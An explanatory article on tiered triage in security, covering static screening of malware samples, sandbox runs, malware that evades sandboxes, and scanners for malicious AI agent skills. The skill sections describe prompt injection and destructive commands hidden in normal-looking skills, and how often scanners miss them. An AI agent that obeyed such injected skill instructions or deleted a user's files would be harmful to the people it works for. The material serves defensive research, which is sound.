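# Tiered triage: cheap static screening before costly dynamic analysis

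## What is tiered triage, and why not run every sample?

Tiered triage is a way to find malicious items in a large stream when examining each one thoroughly would take too many resources. Every item gets a lightweight check that does not run it. Items that this check cannot classify get a more intensive one, usually a trial run on an isolated machine or a review by a person. The method comes from antivirus work, where the items are computer programs. Security teams now also use it on add-ons for AI agents, code that AI systems write, and actions that AI agents propose. The course notes in Portland State University's *Malware Triage* advise analysts to start with lightweight checks and escalate only when they need more evidence.

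### One file, four checks

Suppose an antivirus company receives a Windows program for the first time. Analysts call the program a sample, their general word for any item they have to judge. The company must clear it (accept it as benign), flag it (declare it malicious) or escalate it (send it to a check that takes more resources).

Signature matching comes first. Software compares the file with a blocklist of byte patterns that analysts have taken from earlier malware. It also compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with an allowlist of hashes of programs known to be harmless. If either list produces a match, analysis stops. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built an experimental pipeline called OBELISK and found that this step takes hundredths of a second (*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, 2026). But a malware author can change a file's bytes without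 changing what it does, so a new variant may match neither list.

The file then goes to a static classifier. Static analysis examines a file without running it. A program extracts features of the file, such as the system functions it imports, and a machine-learning model uses them to estimate the probability that the file is malicious. In OBELISK, the extraction takes about 0.26 seconds. The system clears files that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, both set by the designer. Files between the two thresholds fall in the uncertainty band, as ours does with a score of, say, 0.6.

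So the company runs the sample and records what it does, which is called dynamic analysis. A sandbox is an isolated, instrumented environment for doing this. Its software restores a clean copy of a virtual machine, starts the sample, and logs the files it touches, the processes it starts and the servers it contacts until a time limit, typically 60 to 300 seconds according to Portland State University. OBELISK uses a faster method, an emulator, which is a program that imitates enough of Windows for the sample to run. It still needs about 8.1 seconds per sample, some thirty times as long as extracting the static features. A five-minute sandbox run takes more than a thousand times as long as extracting them.

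If the recorded behaviour is inconclusive, a human analyst takes over. In an experiment in *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018), six professional analysts spent between 30 seconds and 90 minutes on each file, and even a 90-minute analysis was far from a complete reverse engineering.

The first tier consists of the checks that every sample gets, and the second consists of the more resource-intensive checks that only selected samples get. Real systems often have more than two steps, and the line between static and dynamic analysis is not always clear. An emulator, for example, runs the sample in a sense, but uses a fraction of the resources a sandbox needs.

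### The numbers that describe a tier

Suppose 1,000 files arrive and 100 of them are malicious. The base rate, the share of incoming samples that are malicious, is 10%. The first tier escalates 80 of the malicious files and 90 of the 900 benign ones to the second tier. Its recall, the share of malicious samples it catches, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign samples it wrongly escalates or flags, is 10%. The escalation rate, the share of all samples that go to the second tier, is 17% (170 of 1,000).

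Precision is the share of escalated or flagged samples that are malicious, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. People easily confuse it with the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign samples that are escalated or flagged. In this example, the first tier escalates only one benign sample in ten, but it still escalates more benign samples than malicious ones because benign samples are much more numerous.

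If the sandbox then detects 60 of the 80 malicious files that reach it, its conditional recall is 75%. The recall is conditional because it excludes the 20 malicious files that the first tier cleared. The budget is the number of sandbox runs, review hours or dollars available in a period. With a budget of 120 runs, 50 of the 170 escalated files have to wait or go unexamined.

### How many samples there are

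The antivirus company Panda counted 63,000 new malware samples a day in 2010. Neugschwandtner, Milani Comparetti and colleagues cited that figure in *FORECAST* (2011) to motivate a method for choosing which samples to run. Their own sandbox ran each sample for four minutes and, although it was large and spread over many machines, had to discard tens of thousands of samples every day. They also noted that malware authors can generate variants automatically, so attackers partly control the volume.

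By May 2015, the file-scanning service VirusTotal was reporting almost 400,000 unique malware instances in a single day. Bambenek (2015), in *Drinking from the Malware Fire Hose*, used that figure to argue for processing samples in stages. He was running almost 200,000 samples a day through static tools, which took three to four hours on one rented cloud machine. His tools extracted the settings of malware families he already knew, which is easier than judging an unfamiliar file, but running the same samples in sandboxes for five minutes each would occupy nearly 700 machines for a full day.

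Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports that the company's systems detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before. The count runs from November 2024 to October 2025, according to The Daily Star's *Half a million malicious files detected per day in 2025*. The figures from Panda, VirusTotal and Kaspersky do not form a single series, because each company counted different things from different sources. Kaspersky's number covers only files that its systems recognised as malicious, so the number of files checked to find them must be larger.

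### One day at a security company

The study by Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues is the most detailed public account of what such a stream contains. They collected every new file that a large security company received through its sample-sharing feeds on Wednesday 18 November 2015, which they chose because it was the busiest day of the week in the busiest week of that quarter. Of the 1,261,882 files, they kept only the 172,612 ordinary Windows executables. Many of the others were documents, web pages, software libraries or firmware.

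Antivirus labels gave 69% of these programs a family name. Almost a third of the set were copies of one worm, Allaple, which was over ten years old and produced a slightly different file each time it copied itself. All 172,612 programs then ran in the company's sandbox. Programs that behaved alike were grouped, and unlabelled programs were given the label of a known family in their group. This left 26,192 programs, about 15%, that deserved a person's attention.

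They estimated that the automated part needed roughly 600 machines for a day, with a five-minute limit per sample, which they considered well within the means of a major security company. About 27,000 programs, 16% of the set, wasted almost 100 virtual machines for the day because they crashed, lacked a component, were corrupt or waited for a user to click something.

The manual work was harder to keep up with. Based on the analysts' reported times, a cursory look at 24,000 of the remaining samples would take an estimated 900 hours. That is a little over two minutes each, with the antivirus labels and sandbox reports already on the screen, and more than 110 eight-hour days of work left over from one day's files. The few thousand samples that needed proper reverse engineering would take additional time. Most of the effort would go on harmless files, since an estimated 63% to 72% of the remainder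 was benign, judging from the analysts' verdicts. But in the full set, five or more antivirus engines had called about three quarters of the programs malicious. The automated steps had removed the familiar malware, so malware was much less common among the files left for the analysts than among those the company received.

This complicates the usual explanation of why nobody runs every sample. At least in 2015, a large company could run every Windows program it received, as happened in this study, but it could not have people examine every one that remained. Six hundred machines also covered less than a seventh of that day's files. The table scales the measured times to Kaspersky's half million files a day, assuming each machine handles one sample at a time around the clock.

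| Check | Time per sample | Needed for 500,000 samples a day |
|---|---|---|
| Static features (Ponte and colleagues) | 0.26 seconds | 1.5 machines |
| Emulation (Ponte and colleagues) | 8.1 seconds | 47 machines |
| Sandbox run (Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues) | 5 minutes | about 1,740 machines |
| Analyst's cursory look (Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues) | 2.25 minutes | about 2,340 people working eight hours |

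The times come from different hardware and years, so only the rough proportions matter. The analyst's look is shorter than the sandbox run, but it requires a person and depends on the sandbox report.

### Microsoft Defender's layers

Tiers save time as well as money. A user who has just double-clicked a file will not wait five minutes for a scan to finish before it opens. Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, shows how a commercial product handles this constraint, and Microsoft has published more about its design than most vendors have about theirs.

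Microsoft Defender first checks a file on the user's own computer. Microsoft's documentation lists lightweight machine-learning models that classify the file within milliseconds, heuristic rules, and an emulator that unpacks the file and examines how it would behave. If these checks are inconclusive, Defender sends metadata (the file's hashes, size, signer and origin) to Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft says the cloud service can often classify the file from this metadata within milliseconds. If it can't, it can request the file itself. Larger models then analyze the full contents and return a result within seconds, and the service can also run the file in a sandbox, which is called detonation.

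Meanwhile, Defender can stop the file from opening for 10 seconds by default, and administrators can add up to 50 more. An ordinary sandbox run takes longer than the default hold, and most take longer than the maximum. So for many files, the sandbox verdict will come too late for the first person who opens the file and will protect only those who open it later.

Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes one such case. At 11:17 a.m. on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded the new ransomware Bad Rabbit, disguised as a Flash update. Defender's metadata models rated the file suspicious, but not enough to block it. Defender held the file and uploaded it, and a neural network put the probability of malware at 81.6%. The default threshold for blocking was 90%, so Defender let the ransomware run. Eight more people were infected while the sandbox analysed the file. Adding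 the recorded behaviour to the static features raised the score to 90.7%, and Defender blocked the file for the tenth user, 14 minutes after the first.

The second tier succeeded here by less than a percentage point. Microsoft notes that customers could have been protected from the start if they had chosen a lower blocking threshold, but with more false alarms on legitimate programs.

Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) describes cloud queries as "relatively rare" and requests for the file itself as rarer still. Softpedia's *Windows Defender uses machine learning to block malware*, reporting on a Microsoft paper, states that about 97% of malware was detected on the user's computer and the remaining 3% was left to machine learning and the cloud. Because these shares add up to 100%, they can only cover malware that Defender caught at some point, not malware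 that every layer missed.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Ponte and colleagues write that industrial secrecy lets outsiders infer only part of the internal structure of commercial detectors. Public product tests measure detection rates and false alarms, but they don't show what each layer did or what resources it used. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues had access to a company's feeds, sandboxes and analysts but could not describe the pipeline it actually used. Most of the measured evidence on tiered triage therefore comes from pipelines that researchers built themselves.

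### The same problem outside antivirus

The same tradeoff applies to newer kinds of samples, such as agent skills. An agent skill is a package of written instructions and optional scripts that an AI agent loads and follows, and anyone can publish one. CNews' *Горизонт планирования сокращается* (2026), a report on Kaspersky's annual security review, lists the discovery of more than 600 malicious skills in the hub for the agent OpenClaw among the year's notable incidents. A hub can scan the text of every skill with few resources, but giving each one to a live agent in a sandbox and watching what happens takes far more.

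Reviewers are the scarce resource when AI writes code. In IT-Online's *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (2026), Kaspersky's experts say that such code takes minutes to produce but may take days to review. They expect more unreviewed code to end up in company systems as a result.

There is the least time for checking when the samples are a running agent's actions. An agent may propose hundreds of commands in an hour, and it has to wait while each one is judged before taking effect. A quick automatic check can examine every command, but a person has time to review only a few.

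## What can be learned from a sample without running it?

Besides instructions, a program file contains text, icons, a timestamp and traces of the tools that built it. A scanner can examine all of this before the program runs. Some first tiers look for an exact match with something already known. Others calculate a score from measurements of the file, and the newest use a language model to analyze the code.

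### Exact matches

A hash matches only identical copies of a file. To catch variants, analysts choose byte patterns that appear in every known sample of a malware family and, ideally, in no harmless program.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, described a minimal scanner that refused to run any program whose first line was 1234567, the line that began every program infected with his virus. This stopped every copy of the virus, but an attacker could get past the scanner by shortening the line to 123456. Cohen also sketched a virus that inserts random, meaningless statements into each new copy of itself, which produces variants without any work from the attacker.

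A signature match is strong evidence, but someone must have identified the malware first, and *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) notes that writing signatures can take analysts a lot of work. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal detected at first. When VirusTotal scanned the files again a month or more later, at least five products detected each one. Those products also use heuristics and machine learning, so signatures were not the only method that initially missed the files.

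Allowlists have a similar problem with unfamiliar files. Raff and Nicholas cite a study of 100 million computers in which 94% of the applications appeared on only one machine. No list of known harmless hashes could cover them. A company can extend its allowlist by trusting every program with a valid digital signature, a cryptographic proof of who released it. However, the malware LockerGoga, Stuxnet and Flame all got past antivirus protection with valid signatures (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020, *When Malware is Packin' Heat*).

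### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen also proved that no program can always tell, by examining another program's code, whether it is a virus. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs. Suppose a procedure D correctly labels any program "virus" or "not a virus". An attacker can then write a program that contains D and runs it on the program's own code. If D returns "virus", the program exits without infecting anything. If D returns "not a virus", it infects other programs. D is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

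In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), Evans derives the same result from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this for every input. Suppose someone adds an infection routine to the end of a program that cannot itself infect anything. The combined program is a virus only if the original part finishes, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Similar arguments apply to almost any other behaviour one might want to detect.

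This result rules out only a detector that always gives an answer and is right about every possible program. As Evans explains, a detector can still be right nearly all the time. It can even avoid one type of error completely, since a scanner that flags everything never misses a virus.

A first tier can also escalate a file instead of clearing or flagging it. The proof does not rule out a check that is right every time it clears or flags a file, as long as it escalates the difficult ones. The second tier is not guaranteed to classify every file correctly either, because Cohen extended his argument to detection by behaviour. He concluded that defenders might accept some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number of them.

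### Turning a file into a score

A static classifier uses statistics computed from a file without running it. Joyce and colleagues convert each Windows program into a list of 2,568 numbers. Some count how often each byte value occurs. Others measure entropy, or how random the bytes look, which is high for compressed and encrypted data. The list also covers the file's sections, the system functions it imports, details of its digital signature, and 76 strings or text patterns that may hint at its purpose. Another 88 numbers record errors and warnings from the software that parses the file, because malware often has a malformed structure.

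A boosted-tree model then turns the numeric features into a score. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the entropy is above a certain value. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which holds a positive or negative number. The training software builds one tree, then fits each new tree to the errors that remain after the previous ones. To score a new file, the model adds the numbers from the leaves the file reaches and converts the sum *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

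Suppose one tree adds 0.3 because part of the file has very high entropy, another subtracts 0.1 because the file imports only common functions, and the other trees together add 0.2. The sum is 0.4, which gives a probability of about 0.6. This score put the example file from the previous section in the uncertainty band.

Joyce and colleagues' model has 500 trees with up to 64 leaves each. It caught 94.5% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, was 0.995. Simple models like this have performed well against more complex ones. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) found that an untuned one outperformed a then-recent deep-learning detector.

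These results probably overstate how well such a model would do in practice. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file benign if no antivirus product detected it and malicious if at least five unrelated products did, and they discarded the rest. Raff and Nicholas warn that discarding disputed files, a common practice, inflates accuracy because those files are often the hardest to classify. They are also the files that a first tier would most need to escalate.

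### Packed programs

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores the original in memory when the program starts. Until then, a scanner can read little more than the routine and a block of random-looking data. Malware authors use packers to hide their code, but software companies also use them to prevent copying and protect trade secrets. Aghakhani and colleagues found that 75% of malicious samples and up to 50% of benign ones in one security vendor's data were packed.

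One study tested how packing affects static classifiers, using programs from 2017. A classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked benign programs wrongly flagged only 2.6% of new unpacked benign programs, but 23.4% of packed benign ones. It had partly learned to detect packing instead of malice. In another experiment, the benign training files were packed with one group of packers and the malicious ones with another. When the groups were swapped for the test, accuracy fell below 13%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

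But packing does not hide everything, because many packers leave parts of the original file intact, such as the headers of embedded resources. A classifier trained only on packed programs, with the same mix of packers for benign and malicious files, misclassified about 12% of each. These clues did not always help with packers missing from the training data. When Aghakhani and colleagues left out a packer called kkrunchy, the classifier flagged 83% of benign programs packed with it, although it did fairly well on six of the other eight packers. A classifier trained on files the researchers had packed themselves missed about 42% of packed malware collected in the wild.

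They also wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program. The classifier could still use file size and entropy, and was 73% accurate. Without those two features, and with the others selected again, its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance.

Commercial products had the same weakness. In February 2019, the team submitted packed programs to six VirusTotal engines that, according to their makers, used machine learning on static features alone. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the packed benign programs, depending on the engine and the packer.

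These figures are old and cover particular products, but the underlying problem may remain. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, trained a neural network on the 2020 study's data and approximated it with a simple decision tree to see which features mattered. They inspected those features by hand and judged that over 85% were traces of packing, file metadata or fragments of text, with little connection to malicious behaviour. Their training sets contained no unpacked malware, which made it easier for the network to rely on packing.

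One way to handle a packed file is to unpack it before scoring it, which usually requires an emulator, as Raff and Nicholas note. *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026) reports that misidentified packers and failed unpacking make later malware classification less accurate. If a file comes from an unfamiliar packer and cannot be unpacked, its static score is weak evidence that it is malicious or benign, so escalating it to dynamic analysis makes more sense than trusting the score.

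### Ordinary commands with a harmful purpose

Agent skills are usually easier to read than packed programs because they consist of plain instructions and scripts. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, built a static scanner for them that combines five checks into a score from 0 to 100:

1. Pattern density searches for dangerous commands and paths to stored passwords (weight 0.15).
2. Statistical anomaly compares entropy and similar measures with those of benign skills (0.20).
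3. Dataflow analysis looks for a chain in which the code reads sensitive data, transforms it and sends it out (0.30).
4. Import anomaly looks for unusual combinations of software libraries (0.15).
5. Capability mismatch compares the skill's stated abilities with what its code does (0.10).

The dataflow check has the highest weight because complete chains are rare in benign skills. A skill gets 5 or 10 extra points when several checks respond, and the scanner flags any skill that scores at least 25.

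Chen and colleagues tested it on 2,266 skills. The 2,000 benign ones came from a public collection. The team made the 266 malicious ones, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills. The AUC was 0.93, but the scanner caught only 62% of the malicious skills at its threshold. Precision was 63% at that threshold and 89% in cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly held back part of the data for testing, so the rate of false alarms is uncertain. Recall differed greatly between types of attack:

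| Type of attack | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration (sending private data out) | 26 of 28 | 93% |
| Steganography (a payload hidden in other data) | 26 of 28 | 93% |
| Plaintext dangerous command | 24 of 29 | 83% |
| Encoded payload | 13 of 29 | 45% |
| Prompt injection (instructions that manipulate the agent) | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Remote script | 8 of 29 | 28% |
| Host destruction (deleting or damaging the user's files) | 0 of 11 | 0% |

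The groups are small, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted attacks may be less well disguised than a determined attacker's. Even a scanner that caught a fifth of all host-destruction attacks would miss 11 in a row about 9% of the time. The better reason to expect poor performance is that none of the five checks responds to these attacks, which use standard commands for deleting files or changing permissions and involve no network connection, encoded data or unusual library. Flagging every deletion command would cause many false alarms.

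A script that deletes a folder of temporary files can look almost identical to one that deletes a user's projects. They differ in what the folder contains and whether the user wants to keep it. Chen and colleagues call this "semantically normal code for abnormal purposes". Cohen also noted this difficulty in 1984, writing that viruses request the same system services as legitimate programs. His definition of a virus even includes a compiler that compiles a new version of itself.

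Static screening can also mistake legitimate software for malicious software. Chen and colleagues also scored the instruction files of 138,133 public skills, without their scripts. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and programs for testing a network's defences, which need dangerous-looking contents to do their work.

The scanner measures how unusual code looks, which is only partly related to whether it is harmful. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the attacks that look slightly unusual, but the scanner would have to escalate a large share of ordinary skills to catch the attacks that look ordinary.

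### Having a language model read the code

A scanner can use a language model to assess a skill's purpose. The prompt contains the skill's files and a question about whether following them would cause harm, and the model returns a verdict. This is still static analysis because nothing in the skill runs.

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared several scanners on the skills from 91 malicious and 50 benign tasks. Two used fixed rules, and two others, SkillScan and a version of MalBench, combined rules with a language model. The team also uploaded each skill to VirusTotal and used its own prompt to ask GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether the skill would lead to unsafe behaviour while an agent worked on an ordinary request.

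| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 91) | Benign skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench, rules and language model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan, rules and language model | 50 | 4 |
| Zhuang and colleagues' language-model prompt | 80 | 2 |

Zhuang and colleagues suggest that VirusTotal found nothing because its signatures match known text, addresses and hashes, while these attacks were hidden in normal-looking workflows. The test may also have contributed, because the team had replaced dangerous destinations with inert addresses for safety, and no signature would list those.

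Detecting 80 of the 91 malicious tasks is promising, but the same team used expert analysis of likely attacks both to design the prompt and to construct 81 of those tasks. The best scanner from outside the team missed 41 of the 91 even though it included a language model, so adding a model does not guarantee high recall. Recall seems to depend heavily on what the model is prompted to look for.

Language models also miss things that simpler checks catch. Chen and colleagues gave 150 of their malicious skills to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and recorded whether it recognised the threat. It recognised 84% of the attacks that execute a binary file, while the static scanner detected 42%. For steganographic attacks, the model recognised only 56% and the scanner detected 93%. The model was working as an agent in a sandbox and could run commands, so this was not purely a reading test.

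Chen and colleagues estimate that a language model reviews about one skill per second, while their static scanner handled 142. At those rates, scoring the 138,133 public skills takes about 16 minutes with the scanner and 38 hours with the model. A hub could feasibly have a model read every skill once, but Chen and colleagues recommend using the model only for skills that the scanner cannot classify confidently. That would reduce the cost by a factor of about 50, but the model would never see a destructive skill that the scanner had cleared.

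Neither method can examine code that isn't in the package. If a skill downloads its script when an agent uses it, the author can serve a harmless version during the scan and replace it afterwards.

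## What does running a sample add, and what does it miss?

Running a sample can expose code that no static check can read, because a packed program has to unpack itself before it can do anything, and a skill that downloads its script has to fetch it. A run also shows effects. Two deletion scripts may look alike as text, but a sandbox records which files each one deleted. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) notes that behaviour tends to stay the same when an author disguises the code. But a run shows only what the sample did on one machine, on one occasion, before the time limit.

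### What a sandbox records

A program has to go through the operating system to open a file or contact a server, using requests known as system calls. Windows programs usually make these requests indirectly, by calling functions in Windows' own libraries (API calls). The sandbox intercepts the calls and records their names, arguments and times in a log called the trace.

*On Malware Diversity and Similarity* (Vitale, 2025) describes a typical sandbox that Vitale and his colleagues built to study Windows malware. Each sample ran for up to five minutes on a fresh copy of a virtual machine with popular applications, ordinary-looking documents and full internet access. The sandbox logged activity involving files, processes, threads (parallel tasks within a process), network connections, background services and the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings). It also logged mutexes,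 which malware often creates as markers to avoid infecting the same machine twice.

Software then turns the trace into a verdict, most simply by adding up points for suspicious actions. Suppose the example file with a static score of 0.6 copies itself to a system folder, changes the registry so that it starts at every login, and turns off a security feature. Each action has innocent uses, but few legitimate programs do all three, so the file gets a high score.

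A machine-learning model can learn such combinations from examples. Vitale's team converted each trace into about 90,000 features, most of which recorded whether the sample had used a particular file or process name. A random forest classified the sample as malicious or benign by combining the votes of many decision trees. Process, file and registry activity accounted for 88% of the features' total importance. Network activity accounted for only 3.5%, probably because more than half of the malware samples lacked some network values.

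### Emulators, virtual machines and physical machines

A virtual machine runs a complete copy of Windows on shared hardware. This makes it realistic, but each machine needs its own memory and storage, and the sandbox must reset it after every sample.

A lightweight emulator, like the one in OBELISK, imitates Windows instead of running it. Vouvoutsis, Casino and Patsakis (2022) used one called Qiling in *On the Effectiveness of Binary Emulation in Malware Classification*. Qiling runs in a container, which uses fewer resources than a virtual machine and resets faster. The trace is also cleaner because no other Windows processes are running. However, the trace contains less detail, and a sample may behave differently if the emulator imitates a function badly.

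Other emulators imitate an entire computer running a real copy of Windows, and are slower than virtual machines. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues used one in *Does Every Second Count?* (2021) because it let them record every piece of code a sample executed. Programs ran 1.4 to 3.7 times slower than in an ordinary virtual machine, and the complete analysis took about an hour per sample.

A physical machine is the most faithful option because it has no traces of virtualisation for a sample to detect. But it can run only one sample at a time, and the defender has to restore its disk after each run. Physical machines are therefore hard to use for a large stream of samples, and more practical for the few that appear to behave differently in a virtual machine.

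### How long should a run last?

Küchler and colleagues found that researchers and companies had set their time limits largely by guesswork. To measure the companies' limits, they wrote a harmless program that contacted their server every ten seconds, then submitted it to VirusTotal and other online services. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it. None ran it for longer than four minutes at a time, and some stopped after 30 seconds.

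They then ran 86,019 malicious and 14,014 benign Windows programs for up to 15 minutes each. They collected the samples between November 2019 and May 2020, and ran the malicious ones on the day they first appeared on VirusTotal. Over half of the samples that ran properly finished within a minute, and 19% were still running after ten minutes.

To measure new behaviour, the team counted basic blocks, short stretches of instructions that always execute together. About 98% of the blocks that ran within 15 minutes had appeared in the first two minutes. Most programs finished early, but even among those that ran for the full 15 minutes, over 90% of the blocks appeared in the first minute.

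The number of system calls grew steadily throughout the run, but most of the later calls came from code that had already executed. Ransomware, for example, can open and encrypt thousands of files with the same few blocks of code. A longer trace of such a sample mostly repeats what the sandbox has already recorded.

Longer traces did not help a classifier either. Küchler and colleagues trained one on 6,000 malicious and 1,500 benign programs that had all run for at least five minutes. Its AUC was 0.968 with the first minute of system calls, 0.967 with the first two minutes and 0.966 with the first ten. They recommend a limit of two minutes, adjusted for the speed of the sandbox. Their emulator was slow, so two minutes in it corresponds to roughly 30 to 90 seconds in an ordinary virtual machine.

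If every run lasts until the time limit, running 500,000 samples a day takes about 1,740 machines with a five-minute limit but only about 700 with a two-minute limit. The difference is smaller when programs finish early.

A two-minute run is not long enough for every purpose. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 study that ran malware for up to an hour, in which only 23.6% of the contacted network addresses appeared in the first five minutes. An analyst who wants to block all of a botnet's servers needs a longer run than one who only wants to know whether a file is malicious. The samples behind the two-minute figure are also more than six years old, and attackers can respond to a common time limit by waiting longer, so Küchler and colleagues advise companies to keep remeasuring the limit.

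### Why a malicious sample can look harmless

Some malware checks whether it is in a sandbox by looking for mouse movements, the names of analysis tools or delays caused by monitoring. If it detects a sandbox, it may exit or do something harmless. Estimates of how common this is depend on the definition. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by the security company Symantec that 18% of samples did not run in a virtual machine. Vitale cites later studies in which 40% to 80% of malware used at least one evasive technique, a broader category that includes techniques that may fail. His team's sandbox used a tool to counter common checks, and this roughly doubled the typical running time.

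Other samples wait for something that doesn't happen during the analysis. The simplest method is to call the Windows sleep function until the sandbox run ends. In Küchler and colleagues' data, 14% of malicious samples called it, but only 3.1% slept for more than three minutes in total. A sandbox can counter this by skipping the wait and moving its clock forward, but only four of the 32 sandboxes they tested did so.

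Some malware needs a particular program, server or user that is hard to supply in a sandbox. Blackmoon, a family of malware that targets bank customers, looks for particular programs to inject its code into. None was running in Küchler and colleagues' sandbox, so the Blackmoon samples exited early. At least 20% of the malicious programs that ran for the full 15 minutes used message boxes or similar windows, and some may have been waiting for a click.

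A sandbox's limited network access can also hide behaviour. *AndroTruth* (2025), a dataset of Android malware, includes sandbox reports for 3,893 samples. All the samples read files, but the sandbox recorded outbound network traffic for only 5.4% of them. The dataset's creators think limited connectivity probably explains the low figure, since malware needs a network to steal data or receive commands.

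Even without evasion or waiting, one run covers few of the paths through a program. A program that wipes a disk on 1 May contains the code for it all year, but that code will run in a sandbox only if the date is right. Küchler and colleagues estimated that a single run typically executes between 10% and 40% of a program's code, averaging about 22%. The 98% figure is a share of the code that runs, not of the whole program, so a two-minute run covers nearly all of the code that would run in 15 minutes but only about a fifth of the code in the program. Much of the rest may be harmless, such as error-handling routines. Researchers have built tools that force a program down several paths, but Küchler and colleagues consider them too slow for services that analyse large numbers of samples.

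A quiet run is weak evidence that a sample is benign, and also weak evidence that it is evading analysis. Küchler and colleagues excluded samples that did too little to analyse, which made up about 10% of the malicious programs and about 10% of the benign ones. A sandbox will therefore clear some malware if it labels quiet samples benign, and flag many programs that merely lack a component if it labels them malicious.

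### Which is more accurate?

In a study first published in 2023, Vitale's team tested whether a classifier that uses a program's behaviour outperforms one that uses only the file. They used 16,611 benign programs and 100 malware samples from each of 670 families. They trained one random forest on static features, another on dynamic features and a third on both. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for test samples from the same families as the training data. It also gives results for malware from about 1,500 new families and for malware with no family name in its antivirus labels.

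| Measure | Static | Dynamic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, families in the training data | 0.957 | 0.926 | 0.948 |
| Families with every sample caught (of 670) | 242 | 465 | 450 |
| Share caught, new families | 81.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| Share caught, no family name | 94.3% | 80.5% | 98.5% |

The static classifier had the higher F1, even though the team had removed samples that showed no behaviour in the sandbox, a step that favoured the dynamic classifier. But the dynamic classifier caught every sample in almost twice as many families as the static one. Its errors were concentrated in fewer families, and it missed every sample in at least ten of them.

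Vitale offers several explanations for the dynamic classifier's lower score. Some samples may have evaded the sandbox or failed to reach a server that no longer existed, leaving gaps in the trace. Many features, such as particular file names, appeared in only a few samples, so the classifier had little to learn from. The evidence that gaps were the main cause is mixed. The ten families on which the classifier did worst all had many missing values, but across all families the team found no significant correlation between missing values and the share of malware caught.

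The static score may also be too high. The malware came from VirusTotal's feed, while the benign programs came from a curated collection of Windows software. A classifier could tell the two sources apart by traces of compilers and build tools, and Mohammed and Zhang warn that it can rely on such traces instead of behaviour. This would help explain why the static classifier did worse on new families, but not why it did well on malware without a family name.

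An older experiment favours dynamic analysis. In *A Comparison of Static, Dynamic, and Hybrid Analysis for Malware Detection*, Damodaran, Di Troia and colleagues (2022) extracted API calls and processor instructions both from the files and from runs. They trained a statistical model of sequences on each set of data, and the fully dynamic approach generally detected malware best. The comparison is more direct because both approaches used the same kinds of data, but it covered only 745 malicious files from six families and 40 benign programs that come with Windows. Vitale's team tested far more varied malware, so its results are better evidence of what a company would see.

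### Why a less accurate method can still help

Suppose a static classifier catches 96 of 100 malicious files and a dynamic one catches 89. If the dynamic classifier catches three of the four files that the static one missed, the two together can catch 99. If it misses the same four, running the files adds nothing to recall. The benefit depends on how much the classifiers' errors overlap and on whether the files that the static one got wrong reach the dynamic one.

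Vitale's results suggest that the overlap between the files that static and dynamic classifiers miss is far from complete. The static classifier had the most trouble with viruses that attach themselves to legitimate programs, because an infected file still looks largely like the original. It caught 88.5% of viruses, compared with 93.9% for the dynamic classifier, but 97.2% of spyware, compared with 82.9%. These are class averages, though, and two methods with different averages can still miss many of the same files.

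Combining static and dynamic features in one classifier does not always help. On familiar malware families, the combined classifier scored slightly lower than the static one, which Vitale attributes to noise from the additional features. However, it caught more new and unnamed malware than either the static or the dynamic classifier. Tiered triage keeps the two classifiers separate, so the second one's accuracy on the files the first escalates matters more than its accuracy on all files.

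### Emulation as a middle tier

Since a lightweight emulator is faster than a sandbox and shows more than a static scan, Vouvoutsis and colleagues proposed placing it between the two. In their design, static analysis removes most samples. The emulator runs the rest and identifies those that belong to a known family and behave like its other members. Only the remaining samples go to the sandbox.

To test whether emulation gives enough information, they emulated 70,477 malicious programs and 1,059 benign ones. They limited each run to one minute, but the average run took 10.5 seconds, close to the 8.1 seconds Ponte and colleagues measured for OBELISK.

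The researchers trained classifiers on equal numbers of malicious and benign programs and got an F1 of about 0.97. The random forest caught 96.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the benign programs. When they used the whole dataset, which had more than 60 malicious programs for each benign one, it caught 99.9% of the malware but wrongly flagged 12.5% of the benign programs. The ratio of malicious to benign programs in the training data can therefore change a tier's error rates considerably.

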